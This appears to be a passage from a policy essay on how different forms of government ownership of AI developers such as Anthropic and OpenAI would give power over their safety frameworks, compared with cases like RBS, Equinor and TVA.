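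The size of a stake is a poor guide to how much control it gives. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro 2026) points out that a nonprofit holds only 26% of OpenAI's stock but can appoint its entire board. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it described a structure in which two special shares with no claim on its profits would control the company. The Trust would hold one that lets it appoint most of the directors, and a company owned by the founders would hold the other, with 50.1% of the votes.

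Suppose the government bought half of Anthropic's ordinary shares under this structure, and all the ordinary shares split the remaining votes equally. It would own half of the company's value but have only about 25% of the votes. It could not change the framework unless the Trust's directors agreed. If it took over only the two special shares, it would control the company while owning almost none of its value.

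Porcaro thinks a government might be able to seize those two shares for far less than the $1.4 trillion at which Anthropic hoped to go public. The US Constitution requires "just compensation", but the price could be low because the shares have no economic value. He also expects shareholders to sue, and says a court might be sceptical of such a new approach.

The table shows how much formal power four kinds of ownership would give a government over a safety framework.

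| Form of ownership | Formal power over the framework | Closest case in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Passive 5% stake | None if the shares carry no votes or the state must vote with the board | Intel |
| Listed company with a state majority | The state can choose directors who will change it, but other shareholders can object or sue | Equinor |
| Full ownership | The state can choose the whole board and has no other shareholders to answer to | TVA, or EDF since 2023 |
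| Government agency | Officials can set the rules themselves, within the law | None |

A government with a small stake in a company can agree to give up the influence its votes would bring, as LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* notes of the Intel deal. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* suggests that governments take small, non-voting stakes in AI developers that benefit from public computing power or defence contracts.

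The R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* objects that even a minority stake is a means of control if it comes with political influence. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* warns more cautiously that stakes can politicise company decisions without sufficient constraints on the government. Both are right that formal votes aren't the only source of influence. But the US government restricted access to Anthropic's models without controlling the company, so a 5% stake would add to the power it already has over developers.

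*Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Sanders's call for the government to have "equal representation" on each company's board. If changes to a safety framework needed a majority of directors, the government could use its half of the seats to block a weaker version but could not impose a stronger one alone. At Anthropic, blocking a weaker framework might still not stop a dangerous release, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make release decisions.

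**A government agency.** Another essay, Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, proposes public ownership of both developers. Public ownership would replace their competing training runs with limits based on the cost and benefit to the public. If the government ran the developers as an agency, their framework would become an internal government rule rather than a voluntary code, and officials might be able to change it without a vote by any board or shareholder.

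Putting every leading American developer under one owner would weaken Anthropic's main argument for dropping its promise to pause, because only foreign competitors could then overtake it. But the owner could relax the rules for all the developers at once, as Sweden's government could with its 55 companies.

### Which cases are closest?

RBS's promise to follow the Equator Principles is the closest match to an AI safety framework. A bank that follows the Principles may refuse a loan for a dam or mine, much as an AI developer that follows a safety framework may delay a model's release. Both codes also involve confidential information and depend on specialists whom a chief executive may want to overrule. RBS kept its promise under a hands-off owner.

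A government that owns a stake in an AI developer may not share Britain's motives, however. Britain always planned to sell RBS. *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) describes the US government's stakes in 40 companies as bids for control with no exit strategy. A safety framework may also require a developer to stop its most important work, while the Principles never required RBS to stop lending altogether.

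If the US government fully owned an AI developer, TVA would be a more useful comparison, because it has the same owner and reversed its position on coal after a change of directors. But TVA has a protected local market, while AI developers compete worldwide. Rising demand for electricity may also explain much of the reversal.

Equinor is the closest match to a listed AI developer with a majority state owner. It has private shareholders, foreign customers and competitors that weakened similar pledges at the same time. It is also the best case for asking whether a state owner would have prevented a rewrite like Anthropic's, because Equinor's managers also cited industry-wide pressures.

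None of these companies makes something that its government wants to use in secret and keep from everyone else. State-owned weapons makers and nuclear laboratories would be closer comparisons on that point, but the voluntary codes in the record come mainly from energy companies and banks.
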